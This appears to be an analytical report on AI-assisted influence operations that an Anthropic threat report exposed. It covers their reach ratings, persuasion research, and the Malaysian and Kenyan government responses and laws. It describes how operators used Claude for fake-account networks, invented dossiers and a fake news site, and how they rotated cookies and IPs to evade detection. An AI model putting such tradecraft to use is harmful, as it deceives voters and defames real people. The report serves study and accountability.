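Anthropic's Category Two rating for the Malaysian operation fits Nimmo's definition, because the operation appeared on X, YouTube and its own website, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into authentic communities.

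Anthropic is less careful about Kenya. It rates the operation Category One because the posts stayed on a single platform, among fake accounts and local influencers. But it also says the operation failed "to reach or influence any real people", which is a much stronger claim. Under Nimmo's definition, Category One material can still circulate among real people in the community where the operator planted it and reinforce what they already believe.

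Influencers normally have real followers, and John, Amnesty International's anonymous source, said this kind of work requires at least 10,000. If the influencers in this case had close to that many, some Kenyans probably saw the posts about electricity prices. Anthropic publishes no view counts for those posts and did not survey possible readers. The rating of One may well be right, but Anthropic has shown only that it found no wider spread.

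### Is the UAE operation really a Three?

Anthropic rates the UAE operation a Three because it ran "across several social media platforms". For a Three, Nimmo also requires breakouts on more than one platform, and Anthropic describes none. On the published evidence, the UAE operation is a Two, like the Malaysian one.

The only posts Anthropic shows from the UAE network are the nearly identical #SudanIslamists graphics that appeared on X on 4 June 2026. The graphics contain no information about the audience, and Anthropic does not give the number of accounts, posts, views or replies.

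If a well-known Sudanese journalist with no connection to the operation had reposted one of the graphics, and the journalist's followers had started using the hashtag, that would have been a breakout on X. The operation would still have been a Two unless something similar had happened on another platform.

Anthropic applied the same loose test to the Bangladeshi operation. It rated the operation a Three for videos on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts carrying them. Yet it gave a Two to the network tied to the Iranian opposition movement MEK, which also used several platforms and relied on its own media and amplifier accounts. Anthropic's descriptions don't support the ratings' implication that the UAE and Bangladeshi operations spread further than the MEK one.

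Anthropic may have evidence that it has not published. For example, some of the 300 influencer accounts may have had large genuine followings, and their followers may have passed the material on. A few such cases would justify the Three.

### Did anyone give the speeches in Geneva?

Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the speeches that the UAE operator wrote for the UN Human Rights Council were delivered. Its overview of trends treats them as delivered, but in its account of the case Anthropic says it cannot confirm that they were. None of the other eight cases involves testimony to the UN, so both passages must refer to the same speeches.

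Anthropic may have mistakenly described a plan as something that happened when it summarised the case in the overview. Or it may know that the two people spoke but not whether they used the operator's text. The account of the case is more detailed and more cautious, so it is safer to rely on.

UN records do not resolve the contradiction. For the debate on Sudan on 15 June, UN Web TV's *2nd Meeting* (2026) lists 16 speakers from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The Council returned to the war on 3 July with an urgent debate on the city of El Obeid (UNOG Newsroom). UN Web TV's *Urgent debate on the human rights situation in and around El Obeid* (2026) also lists 16 NGO speakers. Several organisations, including Human Rights Watch, spoke in both debates.

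These lists give each speaker's name and organisation, but not who wrote a speech or whether an accredited organisation had given its place to a smaller group. Outsiders have no name to look for, and appearing on a list is no reason to suspect someone. The speeches could also have been for a different meeting, since the urgent debate was already the session's 29th meeting.

Anthropic is in a better position to find out, because it has seen the operator's drafts and could compare them with what speakers said in June and July. The UN publishes video of the Council's meetings and automatic transcripts of at least some of them. UN Transcripts' *9th Meeting* (2026), for example, covers a Sudan debate from the previous session. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its Russian state-media case, where it found a post by Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. It has not said whether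 it tried this with the speeches.

If outsiders searched the recordings for speeches that criticise Sudan's Islamists without mentioning the UAE, they would falsely accuse more speakers than they correctly identified, because an honest witness could easily give such a speech.

Even if both people gave their speeches, this would show only that the messages reached an audience. The debate on 15 June had 16 NGO speakers, so isolating the effect of one or two of them would be very hard. Al-Monitor reported that the UAE still featured in the UN fact-finding mission's September findings on who had supplied the Rapid Support Forces. If the operator hoped to keep the country out of such findings, the campaign had not succeeded by then.

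### Why a radio station reached further

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic rated a Four, could broadcast its material on Radio Lengo Songo. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner mercenary group created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also tried to get material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training scheme for journalists.

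The station already had an audience, whereas a new account on X has to build a following, and X can close it at any time. People who have the radio on hear whatever airs next, including those who never use social media. They may also trust a station they have listened to for years, and a national broadcaster's reputation can add to that trust. Malaysia Pulse's domain was only a few months old when Anthropic published its findings, so the site had little time to earn such trust. The UAE operator borrowed Swiss and Sudanese identities to get around the same problem.

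Anthropic concludes that the widest authentic reach in its nine cases came through state media, including radio and global television. That is plausible, but Anthropic publishes no listener figures for the Central African station. The rating of Four is also open to question, because Nimmo reserves that category for material that spreads from social media to the mainstream press or broadcasting. An operation that broadcasts on a station its own side created has planted its material there rather than persuaded an independent newsroom to pick it up. Anthropic's finding that local news outlets also carried the material supports the rating better.

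### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Because Anthropic has no data on opinions, the best evidence about persuasion comes from other settings. The most relevant experiments suggest that AI can be very persuasive once someone is paying attention, but that getting their attention is the difficult part.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 American voters. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

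The single conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, and the hidden arguments by 0.034. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

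The hidden arguments had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of that group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

None of the three operations had a chatbot that the public used every day, so these percentages don't apply to them. A fake account can post about electricity prices before anyone raises the subject, but its posts compete with everything else on X, and most users can scroll past them in a second.

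In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two studies in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations took seven minutes on average. People the models tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had discussed a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

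These effects are large, but the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. The researchers suggest that outside a paid study, the main obstacle would probably be getting people to engage. The three operations mostly published material for people to read or watch, and Anthropic describes no conversations with voters. The MEK network is closer to what the researchers tested, because its operators used Claude to impersonate an activist in live chats with the activist's contacts.

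Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which complicates the Category One rating for Kenya. A campaign that stays within a friendly community may therefore still get some of its members to act, for example by persuading government supporters to vote. The petition studies did not test whether short posts can do this as well as a conversation.

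The closest match to the Kenyan batches of 50 is an experiment on repeated messages. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to reword posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw the reworded posts, others saw identical copies, and a control group saw unrelated messages.

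People who saw the rewritten posts gave higher estimates of public agreement with the campaign's general claim than the control group did, which is the impression the Kenyan operator wanted to create. But the rewritten posts did not significantly increase belief in the claim across the whole group, nor did they raise perceived agreement significantly more than identical copies did. The clearest disadvantage of identical copies was that they made people less willing to share the posts. If the same applies to images, the nearly identical #SudanIslamists graphics may have been a poor way to attract genuine supporters.

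The experiment can't show how many Kenyans saw the operator's posts. It also used claims that many Americans had already heard and rejected. The effect on perceived agreement was stronger among people who knew less about the subject, so the effect could be larger for claims about an obscure electricity tariff than for a famous conspiracy theory.

### Evidence from a real propaganda site

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that worked much like Malaysia Pulse. It posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It made up journalists and filled its pages with other publishers' stories. It copied these almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

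The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After DC Weekly began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers could not rule out that something else at the site had changed at the same time.

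This makes it plausible that Claude helped the Malaysian operators publish more without making the articles less convincing, but it does not show that anyone read them. Some of DC Weekly's false stories did reach a large audience. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Nobody has identified a comparable success for Malaysia Pulse.

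### Networks of AI personas

Some researchers expect more influence from AI "swarms", large groups of AI-controlled personas that coordinate and adapt to replies. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that swarms could fake a consensus far more convincingly than older bots, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Dash and colleagues' findings give this some support, although perceived agreement rose in their experiment without a general rise in belief.

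The three operations were less advanced than fully automated campaigns. The Malaysian accounts mostly inflated numbers, the Kenyan operator prepared posts in advance, and Anthropic does not describe the UAE network's accounts as making their own decisions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, argues that effective operations still depend on local networks, so campaigns that combine people and AI are more likely than fully automated ones. The Kenyan operation fits this pattern, since local influencers helped spread what Claude wrote.

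### Harm without a large audience

A weak effect can matter in a close election, but only if enough people see the material. In a hypothetical Malaysian seat won by 200 votes, 101 people switching from the winner to the runner-up would change the result. If one in every 100 people who saw the posts switched this way, the posts would have to reach 10,100 real voters in that constituency. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the Malaysian platform reached close to that many.

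Most of the French advertising agency's articles attracted little visible interest. A newspaper with those results would probably close, but an operator who produces articles almost for free can keep publishing and wait for one to spread, as the story about the yachts did.

The Breakout Scale could also miss an operation that succeeded with only a few officials. If one of the UAE operator's dossiers had persuaded a diplomat to distrust a UN expert, that would count on the scale only if it led to a policy change or other concrete action, which would put the operation straight into Category Six. Even then, an outsider would have to know that the diplomat had read the dossier.

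An invented dossier can harm the people it names even if hardly anyone believes it. Suppose a foundation receives a file accusing a Malaysian charity of taking foreign money. The foundation's staff may doubt the accusation but still give the grant to another charity to avoid trouble. The accused charity would lose the grant without learning why or having a chance to respond. No such case has come to light in Malaysia, but neither view counts nor opinion polls would reveal one.

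## How did the governments and people named respond?

The day after Anthropic published its findings, Malaysia's communications regulator promised to look into them. Ten weeks later, a deputy minister told parliament that the inquiry had not advanced because Anthropic had not replied. Kenya's government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic about two weeks after the report. Anthropic did not name the targets of the UAE operation, so they had less to respond to.

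### The first calls for an investigation in Malaysia

The MCMC, the communications regulator, denied involvement in a statement on 11 September. The operator had sought a contract with it. Haizan (2026), in *Laporan Anthropic*, quotes the regulator as saying that it would study the report, seek information from the parties concerned, and then decide on a response within its powers. That response could include working with other authorities.

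The denial, as reported, leaves some doubt about the contract. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) describes a denial of any activity to influence political sentiment. Haizan quotes a broader denial that also covers any "dealings" of the kind Anthropic described. The broader denial could mean that nobody from the platform ever approached the MCMC, or only that it never did business with them.

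Neow Choo Seong made the first detailed demands the same day. Neow is information chief of the youth wing of the MCA, a party that represents ethnic Chinese Malaysians, and communications director of Barisan Nasional, the coalition that includes the MCA and UMNO. Neow called the operation "a direct threat to Malaysia's electoral integrity", according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026).

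Neow called on the MCMC, the police and the government agency CyberSecurity Malaysia to investigate together, identify the network's backers, whether Malaysian or foreign, and hold them to account "without fear or favour". Neow also called for new laws and a public explanation of existing safeguards.

Neow asked why a private technology company had found the operation before the Malaysian authorities did. One reason is that the authorities could not see what the operators were doing in Claude. But the fake X accounts and the Malaysia Pulse website were public, and the site's domain had been registered four months before Anthropic's report. Malaysian officials could have found them on their own, although a site with few readers is easy to overlook.

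Neow also asked for an assurance that no similar operation was running undetected. No government could honestly give that assurance, but it could say how many people it has assigned to look for such networks and how many networks they have found, which would at least let voters judge the effort.

On 12 September Azalina Othman Said, a cabinet minister in the Prime Minister's Department and UMNO's information chief, joined the calls for an investigation, asking for it to be thorough and impartial. Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026) reports that Azalina wanted to know who was behind the operation, who paid for it and whose interests it served. The minister also warned that "many comments don't mean many people", according to a Straits Times headline.

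*Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported another call, made on 16 September, for the government to investigate alleged foreign interference and identify who had financed and directed it. Calling the operation foreign interference could narrow an inquiry too much, because the company Anthropic named is in Istanbul but a customer could be Malaysian. Neow's demand allowed for that possibility.

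Neow and Azalina both belong to parties in Barisan Nasional, which is part of the governing alliance, so the pressure did not come only from the opposition. But these parties compete for votes with Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's party, the People's Justice Party (PKR), and one of them, UMNO, wants an early election. An investigation into who tried to inflate Anwar's view count would be less uncomfortable for the Barisan Nasional parties than for PKR.

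### Earlier claims of fake support for Anwar

Malaysians had argued about fake online support for Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim a year before Anthropic's report. In September 2025, Malaysiakini published an investigation into a network of "cybertroopers" on his Facebook page. Malaysians use that word for people who post political comments in an organised way, often for pay.

Meta reviewed the page and said it had not, at that time, found evidence of violations of its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, according to Malaysiakini's *No sign of policy violations on Anwar's FB page, says Meta* (2025). Supporters could coordinate to post large numbers of compliments on the page without breaking that policy, provided they all used their real names.

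In November 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching told parliament that claims of a fake network promoting Anwar were unsubstantiated. The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM, says Deputy Minister* (2025) reports that Meta had found no abnormal activity on the page. Teo also said that many fake accounts exist to promote scams.

Meta's review isn't evidence about the 2026 case because it covered Facebook, while the platform Anthropic identified ran its fake accounts on X. The review also took place months before Malaysia Pulse's domain was registered. No published evidence connects the 2025 Facebook accounts with the Istanbul company.

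The earlier dispute helps explain why opposition politicians were unwilling to drop the matter. They had already heard the government reject a similar claim, and now an AI company said it had seen a request for a million artificial views for the same Prime Minister.

### Should Anwar answer?

On 21 October, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an MP from the opposition coalition Perikatan Nasional, brought up Anthropic's report during a debate on the 2027 budget in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of Malaysia's parliament. Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of PKR, was speaking at the time and declined to say whether Anwar should address the claims.

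In *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*, Sheik Mazrul (2026) quotes Amirudin as saying "I cannot explain that" and that the allegations were for "the parties involved" to explain. He did treat manipulation by AI as a real danger and called for guidelines.

Amirudin had a point, because nobody has suggested that he was involved with the platform, and a party colleague can't know everything that happens in the Prime Minister's office. Sheik Mazrul describes the allegations as linking Anwar to an effort to generate fake support for himself. Anthropic's finding is narrower, because the company saw a request "in support of" the Prime Minister but has not said who made it.

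Anwar has made no known public statement about the request, though he could clear up part of the matter himself. He could say whether he or his staff asked for artificial views, paid for them or received an offer from a company selling them. His staff could also publish his account's view history, which might show a sudden jump. A denial would not rule out a supporter acting alone, and a jump could have an innocent cause, such as a popular speech, but either would give investigators something to compare with what Anthropic reported.

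### The inquiry stalls in November

On 4 November Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil said the MCMC was seeking further information and clarification from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026). This was nearly eight weeks after the regulator first said it would seek information. Wan Saiful said the answer Teo gave parliament on 11 November was identical to the one the deputy minister gave later that month.

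The ministry gave an MP a written reply on 17 November. According to Tjekdet, the ministry summarised Anthropic's findings in it, attributing the operation to a "foreign actor", and said that the MCMC would decide on follow-up measures after hearing from the company. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) also describes the alleged operation as foreign-linked. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) reports that the regulator would use the information to decide whether legal action was needed.

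In its written reply, the ministry also promised to monitor AI misuse more closely and to cooperate more with technology suppliers, online platforms and other authorities, and it mentioned a planned AI law. These plans concern future cases, and the ministry added little to what Anthropic had published in September about the existing one.

Wan Saiful pressed Teo again on 23 November, complaining about the repeated answer and asking how much longer the investigation would take. Teo replied, "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments." Morden reports that, according to Teo, the MCMC had no new information to advance its work because Anthropic had not responded. Teo invited MPs to send anything that might help.

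The government can reasonably argue that it should not accuse anyone based on one company's report. The Istanbul company denies the allegations, and a minister who named a suspect too early could harm an innocent person. Ministers also can't force a company in the United States to answer a letter.

Wan Saiful's complaint is also reasonable. After ten weeks, parliament had heard that the MCMC was waiting, but the reported answers didn't include what it had done in the meantime. MPs can't judge whether the regulator has run out of leads unless they know which ones it has tried. An answer could have listed the companies it had contacted, for example, without naming a suspect.

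The Malaysian government says Anthropic did not respond. Anthropic's side of the exchange is not public, so outsiders do not know when the MCMC wrote, what it asked for or whether the company acknowledged the request. No report of a substantive reply had appeared by early December.

### What the MCMC could do without Anthropic

The MCMC did not need Anthropic's permission to start investigating, because anyone can use the indicators that Anthropic published. Each indicator could lead to another company with records about the operators. The attempt to win a contract could also have left evidence inside the MCMC.

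| Lead | Who may hold records | What the records might show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract the operator sought | The MCMC | Who approached it, when, and what they offered | The regulator would be investigating itself |
| Malaysia Pulse's domain | The company that registered it | Who paid for the domain | A false name or a privacy service |
| Hosting addresses | The hosting companies | Payments and logins | Foreign companies may require a legal order |
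| Fake accounts | X | Email addresses, phone numbers and logins | The operators took steps to disguise logins |
| YouTube channel | Google | Who opened the channel | A false name or a disposable email address |
| Voter records | The Election Commission | Who had received similar data | The MCMC would need a sample to compare |

The contract is the simplest place to begin. Staff could search emails, visitor logs and tender documents for the Istanbul company's name or the wording of its sales pitch, without needing a court order or a reply from abroad. If they found a brochure naming a Malaysian agent, investigators would have someone in the country to interview.

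Such a search could also support the regulator's denial. If the MCMC found one unsolicited email, sent in June, that nobody had answered, publishing it would show that the operator tried to sell the platform and that the attempt failed.

The accounts on X would be harder to trace. Anthropic found that the operators' platform regularly renewed each account's cookies and IP addresses. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a browser, and an IP address shows roughly where a connection comes from. Changing both could make a thousand accounts run from one office look like a thousand separate people, so X's login records might show rented connections in several countries.

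Even so, people who run large networks make mistakes. An operator might once forget to switch on the disguise, or use the same phone number to recover several accounts. An investigator with records for a thousand accounts has many chances to find such an error.

Companies often delete login records after a few months, so delay makes this work harder. The MCMC could ask X and the hosting companies to preserve the records while it sought legal authority to see them. If it had not done this by late November, some evidence from May and June might already have been deleted.

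The source of the voter data might help identify the client. A public or purchased copy of the electoral roll may reveal little, but if the records contained details that only a party or a government office should hold, investigators would have good reason to ask who supplied them. The Election Commission could help once somebody obtained a sample of the data, perhaps from a server the operators had used.

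Some evidence probably exists only at Anthropic. The company may know how the user paid, and it could read the conversation containing the request for a million views. It also knows which opposition politician and civil-society groups appear in the invented dossiers. The MCMC was right to ask for this material, since the answers could save months of work, but it did not need to wait for them before pursuing other leads.

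### Can the regulator investigate this case?

Even a well-resourced MCMC inquiry would face a conflict of interest, because it would have to examine whether the MCMC's own staff had dealt with the operator and whether anyone close to Prime Minister Anwar had wanted the artificial views. Fahmi, the communications minister, belongs to Anwar's party.

None of this shows that the regulator or the minister has acted improperly, but it means that a finding in their favour would persuade few opposition supporters if the MCMC reached it alone. Neow's proposal for a joint investigation would help a little, because police officers could question the regulator's staff, but the police also answer to the government. A parliamentary committee with opposition members would be further from the Prime Minister's control, although it would have less experience of tracing servers and payments.

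The conflict of interest may also make Anthropic less willing to cooperate. If the company gave the MCMC everything it had about the contract, it would be giving evidence to an organisation the evidence concerns. If it shared the dossiers, a government agency would receive invented allegations against one of the government's opponents. A cautious company might prefer to deal with the police or a court.

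There are also legal reasons for caution. US law generally prevents online services from giving the contents of private communications directly to a foreign government, and Anthropic may think this rule covers conversations with Claude. Malaysia and the United States have a treaty that lets either country ask the other to obtain evidence for a criminal case. A request under the treaty would probably be slow and would need a criminal investigation behind it, which is a practical reason to involve the police early.

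Even under such rules, Anthropic could still confirm which Istanbul company it meant and tell the MCMC which legal procedure to use. If Anthropic has sent no reply, it has made it easier for ministers to blame a foreign company for the lack of progress.

The 2025 dispute had a similar weakness. The government relied on Meta's finding that nothing was wrong when the claims concerned Facebook, and it waited for Anthropic to supply more evidence when the claims came from Anthropic. In both cases an American company held most of the relevant information, and Malaysians could not independently check what it said.

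### Kenya's agreement with Anthropic

In Kenya, the Capital FM article *AI Plot to Divide Opposition Ahead of 2027 Exposed*, which allAfrica republished on 11 September, relies on Anthropic's report. It quotes no response from Energy Minister Opiyo Wandayi, whom the posts praised, or from Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta, whom they attacked. It also does not quote the government or the election commission.

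The article devotes a whole subsection to Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of government involvement, but leaves out the company's view that the operation was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition".

The case gave some support to opposition leaders, who had dismissed talk of a split as "propaganda" in July, because Anthropic had found someone producing posts about a split on demand. But one operator with a few batches of 50 posts can't account for all the reports of division. The posts praising Wandayi could hurt him as well as help him. A minister can't easily prove that he didn't order praise, and voters who learn that some of his supporters were invented may doubt the real ones.

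By 25 September, Kenya had signed a Joint Declaration with Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the declaration sets up a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications of the technology. Governments and companies often use such declarations to announce joint plans, and leave money, deadlines and specific duties to later agreements.

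The declaration may have little to do with the report, although Whitehead's headline places it "Days After Being Named in the Company's Threat Report". Officials and company lawyers usually need more than two weeks to negotiate a joint text, so the talks probably began before Anthropic published its findings. The declaration is not evidence that Kenya was trying to repair its reputation or that Anthropic was trying to make up for the report.

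The agreement gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with a government whose minister benefited from the posts. An opposition supporter could fairly ask whether the company would be as willing to expose a second pro-government operation during the 2027 campaign. In Anthropic's favour, it named the minister and published the first case while the agreement was probably under discussion. The company chose which cases to include in the report, and leaving Kenya out would have been easier.

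A cooperation framework could help before the election. For example, if Anthropic caught another operator writing posts that gave a false polling date, Kenyan election officials would need to know within hours. An agreed contact would let Anthropic warn them without first working out whom to call. To be fair to all parties, the contact should be at the election commission rather than in a ministry run by one of the candidates' allies.

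The agreement also contrasts oddly with Malaysia, where ministers were still reporting in November that Anthropic had not answered them. But signing a declaration is different from disclosing a user's records, and the Kenyan agreement is not evidence that Anthropic has told the government who ran the "SHANKI" account. The government might be connected to the client, which would make it a questionable recipient of that information.

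### The UAE operation's unnamed targets

Malaysian and Kenyan politicians could learn from the news that an operation had concerned them, but the 18 members of the European Parliament on the UAE operator's list could not, because Anthropic gave only their number. The 18 make up 2.5% of the Parliament. Members who had campaigned on Sudan might suspect that they were more likely than others to be on the list, but they would have no proof.

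European lawmakers and journalists could ask Anthropic whether it holds personal data about them. EU data protection law gives people the right to find this out from a company and, in many cases, to receive a copy of the data. Anthropic might argue that an exception applies, for instance because disclosure would affect someone else's rights, but it would normally have to give a reason.

UN Special Rapporteurs can write to companies and governments about alleged abuses, and the UN later publishes most of these letters with any replies. A rapporteur could ask Anthropic whether a dossier existed and ask the UAE whether any official had commissioned it. The UAE's known statements about Sudan concern a separate accusation about its role in the war. The UAE would not have to answer the rapporteur, but if the UN published the letter, diplomats could see that it had not replied.

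The Sudanese human rights organisation whose identity the operator used faces the hardest choice. If it comes forward, it can disown the speeches, but delegates may associate it with the affair for years. If it stays silent, every similar group comes under suspicion. The other groups could each deny that they were the one, but so few organisations work on the subject that enough denials might identify it anyway.

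Publicity could also put the Sudanese group's UN accreditation at risk, if it has any. A UN committee of governments reviews which non-governmental organisations may take part in meetings, and it can recommend suspending a group's accreditation. A government that disliked the Sudanese group's work could cite the case as a reason to remove its accreditation, even though the group was a victim. Anthropic could reduce that risk by giving the group a private letter confirming that somebody else had used its identity. The group could show the letter to UN officials if challenged, without first making its name public.

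## What protects elections in Southeast Asia from services like this?

No single Malaysian law prohibits the kind of service Anthropic described. Several laws cover parts of it, but they work best against people in Malaysia and large, licensed platforms. Anthropic places the seller in Istanbul, the fake accounts were on a social network that had avoided licensing, and nobody has identified the client.

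### Who can compel whom

If the Malaysian police wanted the seller's customer list, the payment details for the Claude account and the login records of the fake X accounts, they would have to ask both Turkey and the United States for help. A Turkish court could order the seller to hand over the list, but the other two requests would probably need an American court, because Anthropic and X are American companies. Governments often refuse to use compulsory powers for a foreign case unless the conduct is also a crime at home, and inflating a politician's view count may not be one.

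In Malaysia, the police could question a client and search an office, and the communications regulator, the MCMC, could have local internet providers block the Malaysia Pulse website. That would make the client the easiest party to punish, but the records that might identify them are probably abroad.

Malaysian laws differ in how much of the problem they reach. The last row of the table is a proposal.

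| Law | Fake accounts | Paid manipulation | Foreign sellers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act | Only if the posts are unlawful | No specific rule | In principle, if they provide a service in Malaysia | The MCMC has argued that it reaches one |
| Online Safety Act | Only harmful posts on licensed platforms | No | No | Only if they hold a licence |
| Election Offences Act | Only if the posts stir up hostility to sway votes | Limits on candidates' spending | Hard to enforce abroad | No specific rule |
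| Personal Data Protection Act | No | No | Little, if they handle the data abroad | Little, for the same reason |
| AI Governance Bill | If the AI system is meant to break another law | On the same condition | If the system or its user is in Malaysia | Yes, as developers |

### Communications law and the gap around X

Malay Mail (2026) reports that the MCMC says the Communications and Multimedia Act applies to anyone who provides a relevant service in Malaysia, even from abroad. Since 1 January 2026, the law has treated every social media or messaging service with at least eight million Malaysian users as a licence holder. A foreign licence holder must appoint a representative in Malaysia to accept legal documents and help with the MCMC's requests for data. Breaking the licence conditions is an offence.

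YouTube is one of these services, so the Malaysian operation's channel, which had one video, was on a licensed platform. The thousand fake accounts were on X, which was exempt because the company reported fewer than eight million users in Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt to review 8m user threshold for socmed licence after Grok incident*. The Sun's *Govt reviews X licensing after Grok misuse* reports that Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil told parliament that online harm doesn't stop because a platform is below the threshold. In January, Wong (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review minimum user threshold for mandatory social media licensing* that the ministry was reviewing the threshold. Unless that review has extended licensing to X, the MCMC has no local representative to whom it can send a demand for the fake accounts' records.

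The dispute that prompted the review shows what the regulator can do without a licence. Users of Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, had been making sexual images of real people. The MCMC sent removal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026 and said neither company had acted on them, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). It ordered a restriction on Grok on 11 January, Wong (2026) reports in *MCMC to take legal action against X over Grok misuse*. Two days later it announced that it had appointed solicitors to sue, according to Bernama's *MCMC To Take Legal Action Against X* (2026).

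The MCMC argued that both companies could be liable for images users generated, because the companies controlled Grok's design and safeguards. It could try the same argument against Anthropic, since Claude helped build the network of fake accounts. Anthropic would have a better defence, because Claude refused some of the requests and the company closed the account. Blocking Claude in Malaysia would also achieve little in a case like this one, because an operator in Istanbul could still use it while Malaysians lost the service.

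The regulator can pursue someone only for an offence. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act covers false messages sent with intent to annoy or harass someone, so it might apply to the invented dossiers if the operators sent them to anyone. It fits the rest of the operation poorly, because a post praising the Prime Minister is not harassment and an artificial view contains no message.

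Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. In December 2024, Malaysia's Parliament approved a power to make companies preserve communications data, but as of July 2025 the minister had not set a date for it to take effect, according to Abdul Kadir and Kamaruzaman (2025) in *Overview on the Communications and Multimedia (Amendment) Act 2025*.

### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, requires licensed platforms to protect users from harmful content. A separate Malay Mail (2026) article on the Act reports that platforms must remove scams and child sexual abuse material without waiting for a complaint. The MCMC can order them to take down other harmful content. A platform that ignores such an order can be fined up to 1 million Malaysian ringgit, plus 100,000 ringgit for each further day. Platforms that fail in the Act's wider duties face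 penalties of up to 10 million ringgit.

The Act's list of harmful content includes material that may promote hostility among the public, so it could cover posts inciting anger over race or religion. It does not treat a false identity as harmful in itself, so a platform could comply with the list and still host a thousand fake Malaysian accounts praising a minister. The MCMC's deputy managing director, Eneng Faridah Iskandar, told Malay Mail that the law's real targets were paedophiles and scammers.

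### Election offences and voter data

Malaysia's Election Offences Act 1954 mainly covers bribery, intimidation and candidates' spending. It also makes it a crime to promote hostility between races or classes to influence how people vote. This offence comes closest to covering a platform that targeted voters by race, religion and royalty, but a prosecutor would need a post or message as evidence, and Anthropic has not published one that used the constituency profiles.

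Malaysia's spending rules are easy to avoid. A candidate for parliament may spend up to RM200,000, but the limit doesn't apply to parties. If party headquarters bought a subscription to an influence platform a year before the election, candidates might never have to report it. Malaysia has debated a political financing law for years. A law that required parties to declare payments to consultants would at least force a party to disclose such a contract or lie about it.

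A campaign can lawfully obtain much of the data the platform used. The Department of Statistics publishes census figures for each parliamentary constituency online, and election results are public. Parties and candidates can buy the electoral roll from the Election Commission, because they need it to contact voters and check for errors such as dead people who are still registered. Someone with a legitimate copy could have passed it to the operators, which would be hard to detect.

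The operators could also have used leaked data. In December 2022 Fahmi asked government agencies to investigate a claim that records of about 13 million people had leaked from a bank, a broadcaster and the Election Commission. Hackers took the details of about 55 million Filipino voters from the election commission's website in 2016, and in 2023 a hacker offered what they said were 204 million Indonesian voter records for sale. Nothing connects any of these leaks with the platform.

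The Personal Data Protection Act does little to protect voters from either route. It exempts the federal and state governments, so it does not bind the Election Commission. It applies only to commercial transactions, so a party could argue that its use of the roll falls outside the Act. A company selling voter profiles is engaged in commerce, but the Act generally does not cover data handled entirely abroad.

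### What the AI bill would add

Malaysia's government is drafting an AI Governance Bill, which would be the country's first general law on AI. The National AI Office published its proposals on 10 July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would regulate "developers", who shape what a system can do, and "deployers", who put it to use. It would cover systems marketed or used in Malaysia and systems used by a deployer established there, wherever the computers are.

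Anthropic would be a developer under this definition. So would the people who built the election platform on Claude, because the term includes anyone who adapts a model for a particular purpose. A Malaysian party that bought access would be a deployer. It is less certain that the bill would apply if the operators worked only from Istanbul and had no Malaysian customer, since the voters they profiled were not using the system.

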